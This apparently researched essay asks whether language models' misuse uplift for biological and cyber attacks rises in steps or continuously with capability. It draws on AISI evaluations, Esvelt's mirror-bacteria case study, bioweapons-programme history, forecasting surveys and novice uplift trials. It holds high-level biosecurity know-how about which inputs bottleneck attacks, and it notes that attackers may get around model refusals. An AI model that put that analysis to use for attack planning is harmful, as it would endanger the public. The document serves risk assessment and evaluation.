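# Does misuse uplift from language models rise in steps or continuously with capability?

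## What it means for uplift to rise stepwise or continuously

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer technical questions, write code and increasingly carry out long tasks by themselves. These abilities can also help someone break into a computer network or start a disease outbreak. Researchers call this extra help *uplift*, and they disagree about how it grows as models improve. Uplift rises stepwise if it stays near zero over a range of capability and then climbs over a narrow range. It rises continuously if each gain in capability adds some uplift and no narrow range accounts for most of the increase.

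The difference matters a good deal for models already released. If uplift rises stepwise, a model below the step provides almost no help with the hardest goals, and developers and governments can focus their precautions on models near the step. If uplift rises continuously, every model already released provides some help with those goals.

Developers cannot withdraw some of those models after release. The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves) on servers it controls, so it can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that release permanently ends the developer's control, because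 users can remove the safeguards and copies run on private machines that nobody monitors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the problem a shared international interest, since parameters cross borders as easily as any other file. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models it had tested were only four to seven months behind the leading closed models at cyber tasks.

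### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with only the internet and other existing tools. The size of the uplift depends on which existing tools are included in this baseline. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied planning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and gave its comparison group a traditional search engine. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI measures help with biological threats against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind measures help with cyberattacks against a world without generative AI.

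Even internet access alone is no longer a fixed baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, warns that search engines now include AI, so people in an "internet only" group may get a model's help without asking for it. The meaning of "uplift" also varies. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has used the word for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human user in the comparison.

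Uplift can also be measured against the models people already have. This is a form of marginal risk, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied to open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* by considering what they add to pre-existing technologies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison and judges its model's contribution to biological-weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". The comparison is useful before a release, but it can completely hide a continuous rise. Suppose 2 people in 100 can complete a task with the internet, and each of five successive models raises that number by one. The developer of each model could fairly call its one-point increase over the previous model immaterial, yet the success rate with the fifth model is 7%, compared with 2% with the internet. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations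 for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to such comparisons for this reason, especially for open-weight models, because nobody can take back the earlier releases that make up the baseline.

The same result can also be expressed as relative uplift, the ratio between the success rates with and without the model, or as absolute uplift, the difference between them in percentage points. If a model raises success from 2% to 6%, relative uplift is 3 and absolute uplift is 4 points. If it raises success on an easier task from 40% to 60%, relative uplift is 1.5 but absolute uplift is 20 points. A high ratio can therefore result from a very low baseline success rate. Conversely, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that state programmes may gain little in relative terms because they are already capable, but that even a modest improvement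 could matter more in their hands.

Some studies compare odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The resulting ratio is easy to mistake for relative uplift. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used models to write a laboratory protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean about 34% succeeded with a model, a relative uplift of 3.4. If 50% had succeeded, it would mean about 82% with a model, a relative uplift of roughly 1.6.

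### Three shapes of curve

A hypothetical graph shows model capability on the horizontal axis, using an invented scale from 0 to 100, and absolute uplift on one very hard task on the vertical axis. The best model on the scale gives an uplift of 20 percentage points.

With a true jump, uplift is zero for every model below a capability of, say, 60 and 20 points for every model above it. With a steady slope, every 10 units of capability add 2 points of uplift. A steep S-shape is nearly flat at the bottom, climbs quickly in the middle and flattens again at the top. Uplift might then be about 1 point at a capability of 50 and 19 points at 70.

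An older model with a capability of 40 gives no uplift on the jump and 8 percentage points on the slope. On the S-shape it gives about 0.05 percentage points, or roughly one extra success in 2,000 attempts.

Much of the argument about terms comes from the S-shaped curve. By the definitions at the start of this section, it is a stepwise rise, because about 18 of the 20 points of uplift arrive within a fifth of the capability scale. It can still look continuous, since it has no break and each small gain in capability between 50 and 70 brings a gain in uplift. Its appearance also depends on where the models fall on the scale. Two successive models at 48 and 72 would make it look like a jump, while a dozen spread across the same range would make it look like a ramp. A steep S-shape is a serious possibility, and more than a compromise between the other two shapes, because steady gains at each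 stage of a long task can produce this kind of curve in completed attempts.

Scoring can also make continuous improvement look like a step. AISI grades model-written protocols out of ten and treats anything under five as infeasible, because at least one essential component is missing. A model that improves from 4 to 5 therefore crosses the threshold, while a larger improvement from 2 to 4 leaves it below. Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, set thresholds of this general kind for its own models and found them "far more ambiguous" than it had expected.

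Researchers have already had a version of this dispute about language models' abilities in general. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that appear only in larger models, with performance near chance up to a critical scale and well above chance beyond it. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might come from the choice of measure. A test that accepts only an exact answer gives no credit for getting closer, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises smoothly and predictably over the same range.

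This reply explains some of the jumps, but probably not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored models on two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures and still found that performance began to improve on every measure only once the models' average error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on a pass/fail measure but rises smoothly on a finer one.

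The choice of measure is less arbitrary for misuse than for an exam, because some measures are closer to harm than others. If an attack does no damage until its last stage is finished, pass/fail scoring is right, and a jump in the score means the danger has jumped too. Partial credit is better when an intruder who gets halfway into a network can already steal something.

### Rises that are easy to confuse

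Uplift can rise steadily with capability and still jump over calendar time, because developers release models one at a time. On the invented scale above, a release that moves the best model from 40 to 65 would add 5 points of uplift in a day. AISI's charts show this effect because their lines track the best model so far and stay flat until a better one appears. When AISI reports that two April 2026 models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen, it is describing progress over time. Doubling times also describe progress over time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) relays an AISI estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Such a trend fits a smooth line through separate releases and doesn't show how uplift varies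 with capability.

Fast progress also makes the true curve hard to observe. Anthropic reports that laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Models could pass through the whole steep part of an S-shaped curve between one trial and the next. Even if progress were slower, a single yes-or-no result on one model would be weak evidence about the curve's shape. This is a reason to follow the recommendation in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) to describe in detail how AI changes what participants do.

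The quality of advice is separate from completed outcomes. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to work on at a computer, some for up to 13 hours. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Chan and colleagues compare that result with a randomised laboratory trial of 153 participants. The trial found that models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete the tasks, although it found modest gains in intermediate progress. One likely reason for the gap is tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually gain by practice or from a teacher.

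Written plans fall between advice and outcomes. Gupta and colleagues had experts grade attack plans, and some that people wrote with a model's help earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction. But the study confirmed a material improvement over public tools only in the radiological domain, one of the four it covered. Advice can apparently improve a lot before attacks become any more likely to succeed, so a smooth rise in test scores is weak evidence of a smooth rise in successful attacks.

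The curve for one attacker may also look unlike the curve for a whole population. Anterola and colleagues write expected harm as a product:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

An extra one-in-2,000 chance of success is negligible to a single attacker, but across a very large number of attempts it produces a steady flow of additional successes. Cybercrime involves very large numbers, with 859,532 complaints made to the FBI in 2024. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that Anterola and colleagues put their modern base rate at effectively zero, so the same increase would probably change nothing for years unless models also led more people to try. Population averages can also hide steps. If a model must reach a certain capability before it helps a given person at all, and that level varies widely between people, each person's uplift rises in a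 step while the average rises continuously.

Uplift also has a separate curve for each level of difficulty, and the curves for easier misuse start to climb sooner. In AISI's tests, models completed about 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and 50% in 2025, when AISI first tested a model that could complete an expert-level task. In an illustrative calculation by Anterola and colleagues, phishing, business email fraud and commonplace malware account for about 73% of the extra yearly cyber harm from AI. The percentage deserves little weight because the inputs are largely the researchers' own assumptions, but it is true that total harm can rise smoothly through many small crimes while the chance of a catastrophe stays the same. California and New York set the threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

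The two views disagree about attacks on that scale. On the threshold view, an attacker must complete every stage, including those that require skills people can't learn from documents, so partial help achieves very little until models can get people through the hardest stages. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley supplies much of the reasoning for this view in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, where she argues that analysts should judge a new technology by its effect on the whole process of making a weapon. On the gradual view, each generation of models removes some obstacles for some people, and danger accumulates well before any model can help with every stage. Zhang and colleagues lean toward this view, concluding that more and more people could obtain enough rare knowledge to attempt serious misuse of biology.

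## The case that dangerous help arrives at thresholds

A biological attack takes materials, equipment, written instructions, practical skill and an organisation that holds together long enough to finish. On the threshold view, these inputs are useful only together.

Suppose 1,000 groups want to carry out the same very hard attack. Of these, 400 can get the equipment, 500 can find and understand the instructions, and 5 have the practical skill. The attack requires all three, so at most 5 groups can succeed. A model that explains the instructions to all 1,000 leaves that maximum at 5. A later model that could replace the practical skill would raise it to 400, the number of groups with equipment. Most of the uplift comes from the model that supplies the scarcest input, and the next-scarcest input limits the size of the jump.

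Even when a project depends on a scarce input such as practical skill, uplift rises in a step only if models become good at supplying that input over a narrow range of capability. If successive models gave the skill to 10 groups, then 20, then 40, the limit on how many groups could succeed would rise gradually. Past weapons programmes provide good evidence that a missing input can stop a project, but very little evidence about how suddenly a model could supply it.

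*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) applied this reasoning to AI and recommended assessing the whole process, not only what a model knows about biology. It concluded that the evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biology, but that conclusion applies to the models of 2024.

### Weapons programmes that had money and documents

Much of the historical case comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists with a colleague. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argued that even a programme that gathers the relevant information and expertise may fail. Her 2014 book of the same name compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes with that of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in 1995. She estimates that the Soviet Union spent about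 $35 billion over some sixty years, Iraq more than $80 million in its last five years of work, and Aum about $10 million over six years.

Only the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded by her definition, which requires a weapon that can cause mass casualties when delivered. Even their results fell well short of what one might expect from their spending.

Her best example of a missing input comes from the Soviet programme. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes an institute that received about 400 pages of documentation from another institute, together with a sample of the organism. Its staff tried for two years to reproduce the work and failed. They then brought in the scientists who had written the documents, and the two teams needed three more years to make a product, which still differed from the original. The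 receiving institute had funding, trained staff, a sample and far more detail than any published paper provides, so it probably lacked the original scientists' tacit knowledge.

Other cases from the interview support the same conclusion. A Soviet institute that recruited leading civilian virologists in the 1970s took about five years to develop weapons expertise, and experienced weapons scientists were teaching the recruits. American scientists, who had no such teachers, told her they had needed about two decades. The pattern also appears in nuclear programmes. Libya and Iraq both obtained uranium-enrichment centrifuges but left them in their crates because nobody knew how to use them. Soviet physicists, who were far more capable, received American bomb designs from a spy and still had to redo the calculations they had hoped to skip.

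Like the 400 pages, a language model delivers knowledge that people can put into words, but it can also respond when a user describes what went wrong, which no document can do. The Soviet case therefore shows that text alone was insufficient, but not how much an adviser available at every hour would have helped.

Aum is the case that most resembles the people who worry governments today. It had money, time and a stable base. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* contrasts the cult's failed biological programme with its successful chemical attacks. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, examined how the cult developed both kinds of weapon. At the launch of that study, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, attributed the difference to skill (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). He argued that growing bacteria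 takes a "hands-on feel", while a person with suitable training can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe.

### Bad management as a rival explanation

These programmes were also very badly managed, which may explain some of the failures. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, the political scientist Jacques Hymans asked how the Soviet programme had accomplished anything if its organisation was as bad as she described. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, argued that the programme had so many problems that its failure to create novel weapons through genetic engineering is a poor test of whether genetic engineering can help create them.

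Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that much of the bad management follows from secrecy. A secret programme limits what its staff can tell each other, so a scientist with a problem may never learn that a colleague has solved it. Its leaders also choose people for loyalty. Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, and South Africa put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities. Any group planning a biological attack has to work in secret, so it would face some of the same pressures.

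This is a good answer, but it doesn't separate the two explanations. The three programmes that failed outright lacked relevant expertise and were also badly managed, and five cases are too few to tell which mattered more. The difference is important for predicting a model's effect, because a good enough model might supply missing expertise but would help less with a paranoid leader or a divided staff, except by reducing the number of people who have to cooperate. When her interviewer suggested that automation might shrink the team, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that new tools create new faults, and that users need experience to recognise and fix them.

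Hymans also objected that when a Soviet weapons facility accidentally released a lethal agent in 1979, tens of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the town. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley responded that the agent was still under development and that an agent alone is not a weapon. Her distinction makes sense for judging a military programme, but Hymans has a point when it comes to estimating deaths, because a project can be very dangerous before it meets its makers' own standard of success. An attacker may therefore be able to cause serious harm without completing the step at which a programme failed.

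Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history supports the claim that inputs work only in combination, but gives much less support to the claim that some future model will supply the last missing input all at once. She holds that the factors in a programme have a greater effect together than the sum of their separate effects, which is the core of the missing-input argument. But she doesn't describe a single threshold either. She writes that biological weapons have no clear milestones like those of a nuclear programme, and that looking at isolated stages distorts the picture of progress. In the interview she complains that people treat each new technology as if it took attackers from 0 to 100, and asks for estimates of how much it helps a particular user, which might be nothing, half a percent or perhaps 10%.

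### Esvelt's four stages

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, looked for stages in the models themselves. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), he asked whether a model could reveal a biological threat unknown to its users. Such tests are rare because they require a real threat that is absent from the model's training data but safe to discuss soon afterwards.

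Esvelt got one from a 299-page study he co-wrote on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. In the study, published in December 2024, he and his co-authors warned that releasing such bacteria could be catastrophic. Before it was published, he asked twelve people with graduate training in biology what would follow if someone created and released a mirror-image version of a common bacterium, which traits would help or hinder its growth, and whether the barriers to growth would hold.

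He randomly assigned ten of them to use Claude Sonnet 3.5 and web search, and two to use web search alone. Each had an hour. One copy of Sonnet then extracted the relevant phrases from each answer, and five more copies scored them out of 100 with a rubric based on the report. For comparison, Esvelt scored a 2010 magazine article on the subject in the same way. He himself also questioned Sonnet and a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, trying not to reveal anything that would earn marks.

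| Source of the answer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Magazine article from 2010 | 36 |
| Two biologists with web search only (mean) | 43.5 |
| Ten biologists with Sonnet and web search (mean) | 28.5 |
| Sonnet, questioned by Esvelt | 80 |
| Haiku, questioned by Esvelt | 5 |

Sonnet gave the ten biologists no detectable help and may have misled them. It often wrongly claimed that the organism could not grow, and most participants appear to have accepted this. When Esvelt asked it for examples and told it to reconsider its answers, whether or not they were correct, it produced conclusions close to the report's. Haiku repeated its mistake under similar questioning.

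Esvelt proposed four stages based on these results. A Stage 1 model, such as Haiku, cannot reason about the threat even when an expert who knows of it asks the questions. A Stage 2 model, such as Sonnet, can, but only when such an expert is asking. A Stage 3 model may reveal the threat to an expert who was unaware of it, and a Stage 4 model may reveal it to someone with no relevant skill. Esvelt had no example of Stage 3 or Stage 4.

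Stage 2 is relevant to the threshold view because the model provides little uplift there. Only someone who already knows the right answer can get it from the model. Between Haiku and Sonnet, the score under expert questioning rose from 5 to 80, but people unaware of the threat became no better at identifying it. If later models follow the same path, uplift on this task would stay near zero through a large gain in ability and begin to rise at Stage 3. A developer that tested its models with well-informed experts would then see the danger one stage early.

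Although Esvelt divides capabilities into stages, he writes that they presumably form gradients, because disclosure is a matter of probability and users' skills vary continuously. He also warns that a model may skip stages, going from Stage 1 to Stage 3 or from Stage 2 to Stage 4 in a single generation. If that happened, a developer relying on the earlier stage to signal danger would get no warning.

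The study is also very small, and Esvelt calls it a case study. A comparison group of two people is too small for the 15-point gap in favour of web search to be evidence that Sonnet made people perform worse. The contrast between 80 and 5 is much larger, but it comes from a single questioner who knew the answers and concedes that he may have helped one model more than the other. Copies of Sonnet graded the answers, including Sonnet's own. The task was also unusually hard, since all 43 people who wrote the report and a companion article had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could flourish in the wild. Other threats might need less expert prompting. Participants only wrote predictions, so the experiment tested the discovery of an idea and not the practical work at which Aum failed.

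### A forecast that models overtook

If experts believe in a threshold, their risk estimates should jump when they imagine a model crossing it. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. It asked them how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028.

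In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. That rose fivefold, to 1.5%, if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory experiments. This condition was a plausible stand-in for a hard step, since co-author Seth Donoughe told TIME that safety experts had long seen such troubleshooting as a significant bottleneck for terrorist groups.

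Most participants expected AI to reach this level after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, reports that OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now outperform human experts on the test.

Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the annual risk is now about 1.5%. But a conditional forecast does not isolate the effect of the test result. An expert who expected that result after 2030 and had to imagine it by early 2026 would also imagine much faster AI progress in general, and some of the added risk would come from that progress. So 1.5% could be the correct current risk even if the test does not mark a threshold.

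Another answer in the survey strengthens this doubt. The experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus in the laboratory. This was slightly lower than their estimate for a high score on a written test, even though making a virus is much closer to an attack. The experts seem to have been reacting to dangerous AI in general more than judging which step is the hard one.

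The institute's later work provides a rough check. After models had matched the virologists, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed a different panel of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The panel's median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3%. Three months later, after learning that models had not significantly helped novices in the laboratory trial described earlier, 65 of them answered again, and the median fell to 0.2%. The second survey also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars in damage, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, they show no sign of the fivefold increase.

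A defender of the threshold view can reply that the real bottleneck was always practical laboratory skill, not what the test measured. The trial result is consistent with this. But troubleshooting also looked like the bottleneck until models became good at it. If defenders name a new bottleneck each time models pass a test, no result could count against their view. They need to name the bottleneck before models reach it.

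Parry and colleagues also asked how the panel's estimates would change if a repeat of the trial with newer models had a higher success rate. The median risk was 0.3% if 5% of the people with models completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. The risk rose roughly linearly, by about 0.02 points for each extra percentage point of laboratory success. As a group, the forecasters did not expect the risk of an epidemic to jump at a particular level of novice success, though the median could hide jumps in individual forecasts.

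The survey's results on safeguards fit the missing-input argument better. In the case where half of non-experts could make a virus, the median expert's estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% with safeguards on both models and synthetic genetic material. Developers would keep model parameters private and guard against attempts to bypass safeguards, and the law would require suppliers of the genetic material to screen customers and orders. If an attack needs every input, removing one should undo much of the help a model gives with the others.

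### Easier goals and recruited skill

Attackers can change their goals and abilities, though the argument so far has treated both as fixed. Philip Egert, another reviewer in Eden and colleagues, argued that terrorist groups weigh cost, timing and certainty, and often have good reason to choose a conventional attack over a biological project that may never work. Aum killed people with chemical weapons while its biological work was failing.

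This switching blurs the threshold for harm overall, since models can help with easier attacks first, but it may sharpen the threshold for the hardest goals. Most groups spend their effort elsewhere while those goals look hopeless. Once a model makes them feasible, some groups may switch back, so the number of attempts rises along with each attempt's chance of success. Attempts can also rise before the chance of success does. Egert's review recounts that al-Qaeda's deputy leader said his organisation became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Some groups do not switch at all. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade Aum.

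Recruitment is a more serious problem for the threshold view. A group that lacks practical skill can look for someone who has it, and a trained biologist who turns to violence already has it. These attackers may instead lack something an earlier model can already provide, such as planning or knowledge of an unfamiliar field. If different groups lack different things, each generation of models will supply the last missing input for some of them, and the total number of successful attacks will rise more gradually.

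Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work suggests that this happens less often than it might seem. Secrecy limits recruits to people the leaders trust. Expertise with one organism transfers poorly to another, so a biologist from a different specialty may not fill the gap, and a group that changes organisms after a failure largely starts again. She also stresses that no individual holds all the knowledge a programme needs. Still, she accepts that a career biologist or a former weapons scientist would have much less to learn than a novice.

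Suppose that, among the 1,000 imaginary groups, all 5 with the practical skill also have the equipment, but only 2 of those 5 understand the instructions. A model that explains the instructions to everyone raises the maximum number of groups that could succeed from 2 to 5. A later model that supplies the practical skill raises it from 5 to 400. The second increase is much larger, but the earlier model has already more than doubled the number.

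## The case that dangerous help builds up gradually

In the example of the 1,000 groups, a model that could only explain instructions raised the number able to succeed from 2 to 5. People who hold the gradual view think such increases are common and add up. An attack involves many tasks, such as searching the literature, planning and working out why something failed, and models are getting better at all of them. Each improvement saves some time or prevents some mistakes. Would-be attackers also differ in training, money and patience, so an improvement too small for most of them is enough for a few. Each generation of models therefore enables more people to succeed, and nobody can identify a single release that made the attack possible.

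Dangerous help builds up gradually only if models improve steadily at the separate tasks, people can turn that improvement into better results, and different people need different amounts of help. The evidence for steady improvement is good. The evidence that people can use it comes mostly from written tasks, and there is very little direct evidence on how much people differ in the help they need.

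### Test scores across generations

AISI tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on more than 280 open-ended biology questions. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%, and models from 2022 scored roughly 23%. Models passed the experts at the start of 2024 and kept improving, and by 2025 the best scored roughly 61%.

Other skills reached expert level at other times. Models first beat experts at written troubleshooting questions in mid-2024 and at troubleshooting from photographs in mid-2025. A developer watching only one of these skills would have seen a milestone, but progress across all of them looks more like a steady advance.

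Some curves do seem to jump. AISI saw the first feasible laboratory protocols in late 2024, but that date depends on its cut-off of five out of ten. Troubleshooting from photographs is a better candidate for a real jump. AISI reports that models' answers were far worse than a doctoral student's advice until shortly before they overtook the experts, but that result comes from only three tasks.

The Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test from the forecasting survey, shows how the same progress can look gradual or sudden. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* explains that the test's questions often depend on tacit knowledge and are meant to have no answers on the internet. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and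 beat 94% of them. In April 2026, a year after o3's release, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. A gain of eight points in a year is unremarkable, but describing it as overtaking every expert makes it sound as if the model crossed a threshold.

Newer models don't always score higher. On SecureBio's test of very rare biological knowledge, the same version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, while the older GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2%. GPT-5.2 Pro refused about 16% of the questions, and SecureBio calculated its score from the rest, so part of the difference may come from which questions it answered.

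Wider collections of tests show the same upward trend. Justen's *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (2025) compared models with experts on eight tests, and Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) reproduces its chart as evidence of rapid improvement. SecureBio now publishes scores covering more than three years and nine companies, and finds that the leading models have passed human experts and are still improving. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher adds that models have nearly reached the maximum on many tests. Scores on those tests must level off even if the models keep improving.

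*FrontierScience* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% on a difficult science test in 2023 and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, while experts scored 70%. Two scores are too few to show whether the rise was steady or sudden. Even a steady trend can speed up, as it has in cyber. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated time for models to double the length of cyber task they can complete fell from eight months to 4.7 months between two estimates made three months apart.

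A more basic problem with using these scores to support the gradual view is that they measure capability, the horizontal axis of the graph in the first section, rather than uplift, the vertical axis. Even if capability rises steadily, uplift could stay flat for years and then climb. To measure uplift, researchers have to give models to people and test how much the models help them.

### Novices with and without models

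Zhang and colleagues tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of tasks, with and without language models. Ten of the novices, mostly from fields such as English, psychology and film, answered questions from six of the sets, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one longer task, of up to 13 hours, either with models or without. People in the model condition could use several of the best models of mid-2025 and compare the models' answers, while the controls had to avoid even the AI summaries in search results.

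The 4.16-fold improvement mentioned earlier is a ratio of odds, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. After adjustment, Zhang and colleagues estimate accuracy at about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, a gain of about 12 percentage points, or about 3.5 times. That gain is large, but most answers were wrong even with a model's help.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, models raised novices' score from 10.4% to 41.3%, and experts scored 31.0%. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The exception was molecular biology, where they scored 25.3% and experts scored 32.5%.

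The comparison with experts doesn't show that models made novices as knowledgeable as experts, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use models, while novices had up to an hour and a half. The comparison is still relevant to misuse, since a would-be attacker might well have more time than a busy virologist.

Models gave no measurable help on one long virology planning task. The controls scored 58.2% and the novices with models 53.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. This may be because all the human participants had received the scientific paper the task was based on, so much of the searching a model could have done was already complete. Some participants also received incomplete instructions, and some models refused to help, which could also have affected the scores. If having the paper explains the result, uplift depends on which part of a task a person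 is missing, as the gradual view would predict.

The study cannot show whether uplift rises gradually, because nearly all the help came from a single generation of models. It found uplift well above zero on written tasks, which rules out a version of the threshold view in which models of that period gave novices no useful help. The trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory used models of about the same age and found no significant gain in completed work.

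### When the user is the limit

In several of the task sets, the novices would have scored higher by handing in a model's answers. On molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices using models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research questions, the best model scored 60.5% and the assisted novices 42.2%.

Novices have trouble telling a model's good answers from its bad ones. In the study, 83% of the participants with models tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. A novice who checks may throw out a correct answer, even though checking is usually sensible. If a model gets 49% of questions right and its user replaces a random quarter of its answers with guesses that are right 5% of the time, the score falls to 38%. Zhang and colleagues found that participants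 who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

People also misjudged which kinds of help were useful. They most often named explanations and information retrieval as the most valuable, and only 12% chose error detection, but analysis of their written responses suggested that correcting major errors explained more of the improvement. Users sometimes lowered the models' performance, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, assisted novices scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone.

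People can become better at using a model after its release, so uplift can grow without a new model. That would make the rise more gradual, and studies done soon after release may underestimate how much the model can eventually help people.

But the gap could also close suddenly. In Esvelt's experiment, much of Claude Sonnet 3.5's ability was out of reach for users who did not already know the answer. If a later model gives the right answer unprompted, or does the work itself, everyone could gain access at once to abilities that had built up over years. What people can do with models would then rise in a step, even though the models' knowledge had grown steadily. This is one of the better objections to the gradual view, and it can't be resolved with test scores, because researchers usually give a model the full question.

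### What written tasks leave out

Test questions are already written and have correct answers, but someone carrying out a project has to notice a problem, describe it and decide when the answer is good enough. *LABBench2* (2026) gives some idea of how much this difference matters. It replaced earlier biology questions with more realistic versions, in which models had to write their own answers and find or read the relevant files. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower, depending on the model.

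Success on separate questions is also weak evidence that a model can finish a whole project. In AISI's tests, models became able to find the information for a biological design task when given only general instructions, but they still struggled to complete the design. The next section shows how steady progress on each part can produce a sudden rise in completed attempts.

Written tests can also understate what a determined person could get from a model. SecureBio's results show how much refusals can affect scores, and attackers may find ways around refusals. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. That figure comes largely from an analysis of what participants wrote about their work, so some may have met a refusal without mentioning it.

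### How individual thresholds produce a smooth rise

Even if written tests were perfect, the argument would need one more step, from help for individuals to danger from a population. It works even if the threshold view is right about every individual. Imagine that each person fails with any model below a certain capability and succeeds with any model above it. Nobody gets partial benefit. The share of the population able to succeed is then:

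share who can succeed with a model = share whose personal threshold is at or below that model's capability

As models improve, they pass one person's threshold after another. Total uplift rises gradually if the thresholds are far apart and suddenly if they are close together.

The table shows two invented populations of 1,000 people, using the earlier capability scale from 0 to 100. In both, the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 60. The standard deviation is 20 units in the varied population and 5 in the similar one.

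| Capability of the best model | People able to succeed, varied population | People able to succeed, similar population |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23 | 0 |
| 40 | 159 | 0 |
| 60 | 500 | 500 |
| 80 | 841 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 977 | 1,000 |

As capability rises from 50 to 70, about 950 people in the similar population cross their thresholds, but only about 380 in the varied one do. An old model with a capability of 20 helps nobody in the similar population and 23 people in the varied one. Every person in both populations still experiences a jump.

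The two views therefore differ on how much people's thresholds vary. Thresholds vary because people differ in training, money and persistence, but a shared bottleneck would make them more alike. If nearly everyone lacks the same practical skill, a model that can teach it will help them all at about the same time. A model whose help no longer depends on the user's skill would have a similar effect.

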